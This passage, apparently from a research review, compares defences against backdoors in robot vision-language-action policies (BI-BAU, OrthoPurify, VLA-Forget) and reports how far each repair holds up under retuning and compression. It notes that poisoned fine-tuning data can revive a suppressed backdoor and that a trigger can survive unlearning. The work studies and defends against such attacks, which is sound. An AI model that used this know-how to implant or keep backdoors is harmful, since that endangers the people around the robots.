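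One experiment tested the two sets of terms separately and together. With only the terms that protect normal performance, retuning brought attack success back up to 74.6%, a worse result than with plain adversarial training. When only the terms aimed at the backdoor were used, attack success after retuning was 6.8%, but normal accuracy fell to 80.8%. With both sets, attack success after retuning was 5.5% and normal accuracy was 84.2%.

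BI-BAU works nearly as well as retraining with the real trigger and needs only 5% of the clean training data. The repair is incomplete, however, and retuning raised one attack's success rate back to 33.8%. When Zhu and colleagues designed backdoors whose internal features overlapped with those of normal images, the repair held but accuracy fell by more than 17 points. They also tested a vision transformer, the type of network that many VLA policies use to process images. The version of BI-BAU in the table cut the success rate of a simple patch attack on this network to 3.3%, but retuning raised it to 55.0%. A second version, which needs to know the attacker's class, cut the rate to 2.7%, and it was below 1% after retuning.

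All of this evidence comes from image classifiers and from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A classifier picks one class per image from a fixed list, but a robot policy chooses a long series of movements, so there may be no single "attacker's class" for the search to aim at. Nobody knows how a six-point loss in accuracy would affect a task with hundreds of steps. The retuning test still describes a realistic danger for robots, because users repeatedly fine-tune policies on new recordings, and a few poisoned recordings could bring back a backdoor that an earlier repair had only suppressed.

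### Removing the backdoor from the weights

Defenders can also look for the backdoor in the weights instead of searching for inputs that trigger it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compared how fine-tuning changes a model with and without poisoned data. Most of the change followed the same main directions in both cases. In each of the six attacks they studied, one direction of the change from poisoned data was almost at right angles to the clean ones, and removing it brought the attack success rate to zero.

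Their method, OrthoPurify, starts from the original pretrained weights and fine-tunes them on a few clean examples for as few as two steps. This is far too little to learn the task, but it shows which way clean training would go. The method then subtracts the part of the suspect model's change that lies in the odd directions:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}$$

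The columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions. If a change consisted of 3 units in a direction that clean training shares and 4 units in a suspicious direction at right angles to it, the subtraction would remove the 4 units and keep the 3. Four existing defences, including clean fine-tuning, each left at least 93% of the squared size of the change in the suspicious directions, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. This fits the account of clean fine-tuning above, since training without the trigger should do little to undo that part of the change.

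The method cut attack success to near zero in experiments on models that describe images or answer questions about them. For a robot, it would suit a user who trusts the original OpenVLA weights but not someone else's improved version. It would not work against INFUSE, whose backdoor is already in the base model, because the subtraction needs a clean starting point. It would also need testing on policies where the attacker's behaviour is a whole task, as in GoBA, because Yang and colleagues trained their models to produce one fixed sentence, which is much simpler to store in a single direction.

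### Removing a behaviour from a robot policy

*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026), which was built for robots, starts from the unwanted behaviour. It needs three sets of examples before it can remove anything. A forget set shows the behaviour to be removed, a retain set shows what the robot should still do, and a boundary set contains similar scenes or instructions for which the robot's behaviour must not change. In the paper's example, the unwanted behaviour is picking up a red cup when the user has asked for a blue one.

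Training then adjusts the vision encoder, the layer that connects it to the language model, and selected layers of the language model itself. The loss combines four aims:

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{features}} - \lambda_2 L_{\text{forget}} - \lambda_3 L_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The first two terms preserve the robot's other behaviour and its internal representation of the scene. The other two have minus signs, so training increases them, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted actions and moves it away from what it used to do in those scenes.

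On OpenVLA with real robot data, the repaired policy completed 78% of its tasks and did something unsafe or disallowed on 5% of probes (its safety violation rate). A method that only pushed the policy away from the forget set also had a 5% violation rate, but completed only 40% of tasks. Changing only one part of the policy left a higher violation rate, at 12% for the vision encoder, 15% for the connecting layer and 8% for the language model. Ranjan and Polyzou conclude that unwanted behaviour is spread across the policy, which counts against a defence that retrains the vision encoder alone.

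They also compressed the repaired model, because compression can bring back behaviour that a repair has suppressed, and developers often compress a policy to make it run faster. Violations rose from 5% to 8% when the weights were stored in four bits. Compression is a milder test than deliberate retuning, and the main experiments don't include an implanted backdoor.

This method is hard to use here because it needs a forget set, which held up to about 150 examples in one simulated benchmark. For a backdoor, these would have to be scenes containing the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't collect them. The defender might still know what harm to fear, and could fill the forget set with scenes in which a robot carries a knife to a bed. But if the trigger is a mug and none of the scenes contains one, training may suppress the action in ordinary scenes, where the robot never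 did it anyway, and leave the response to the mug in place.
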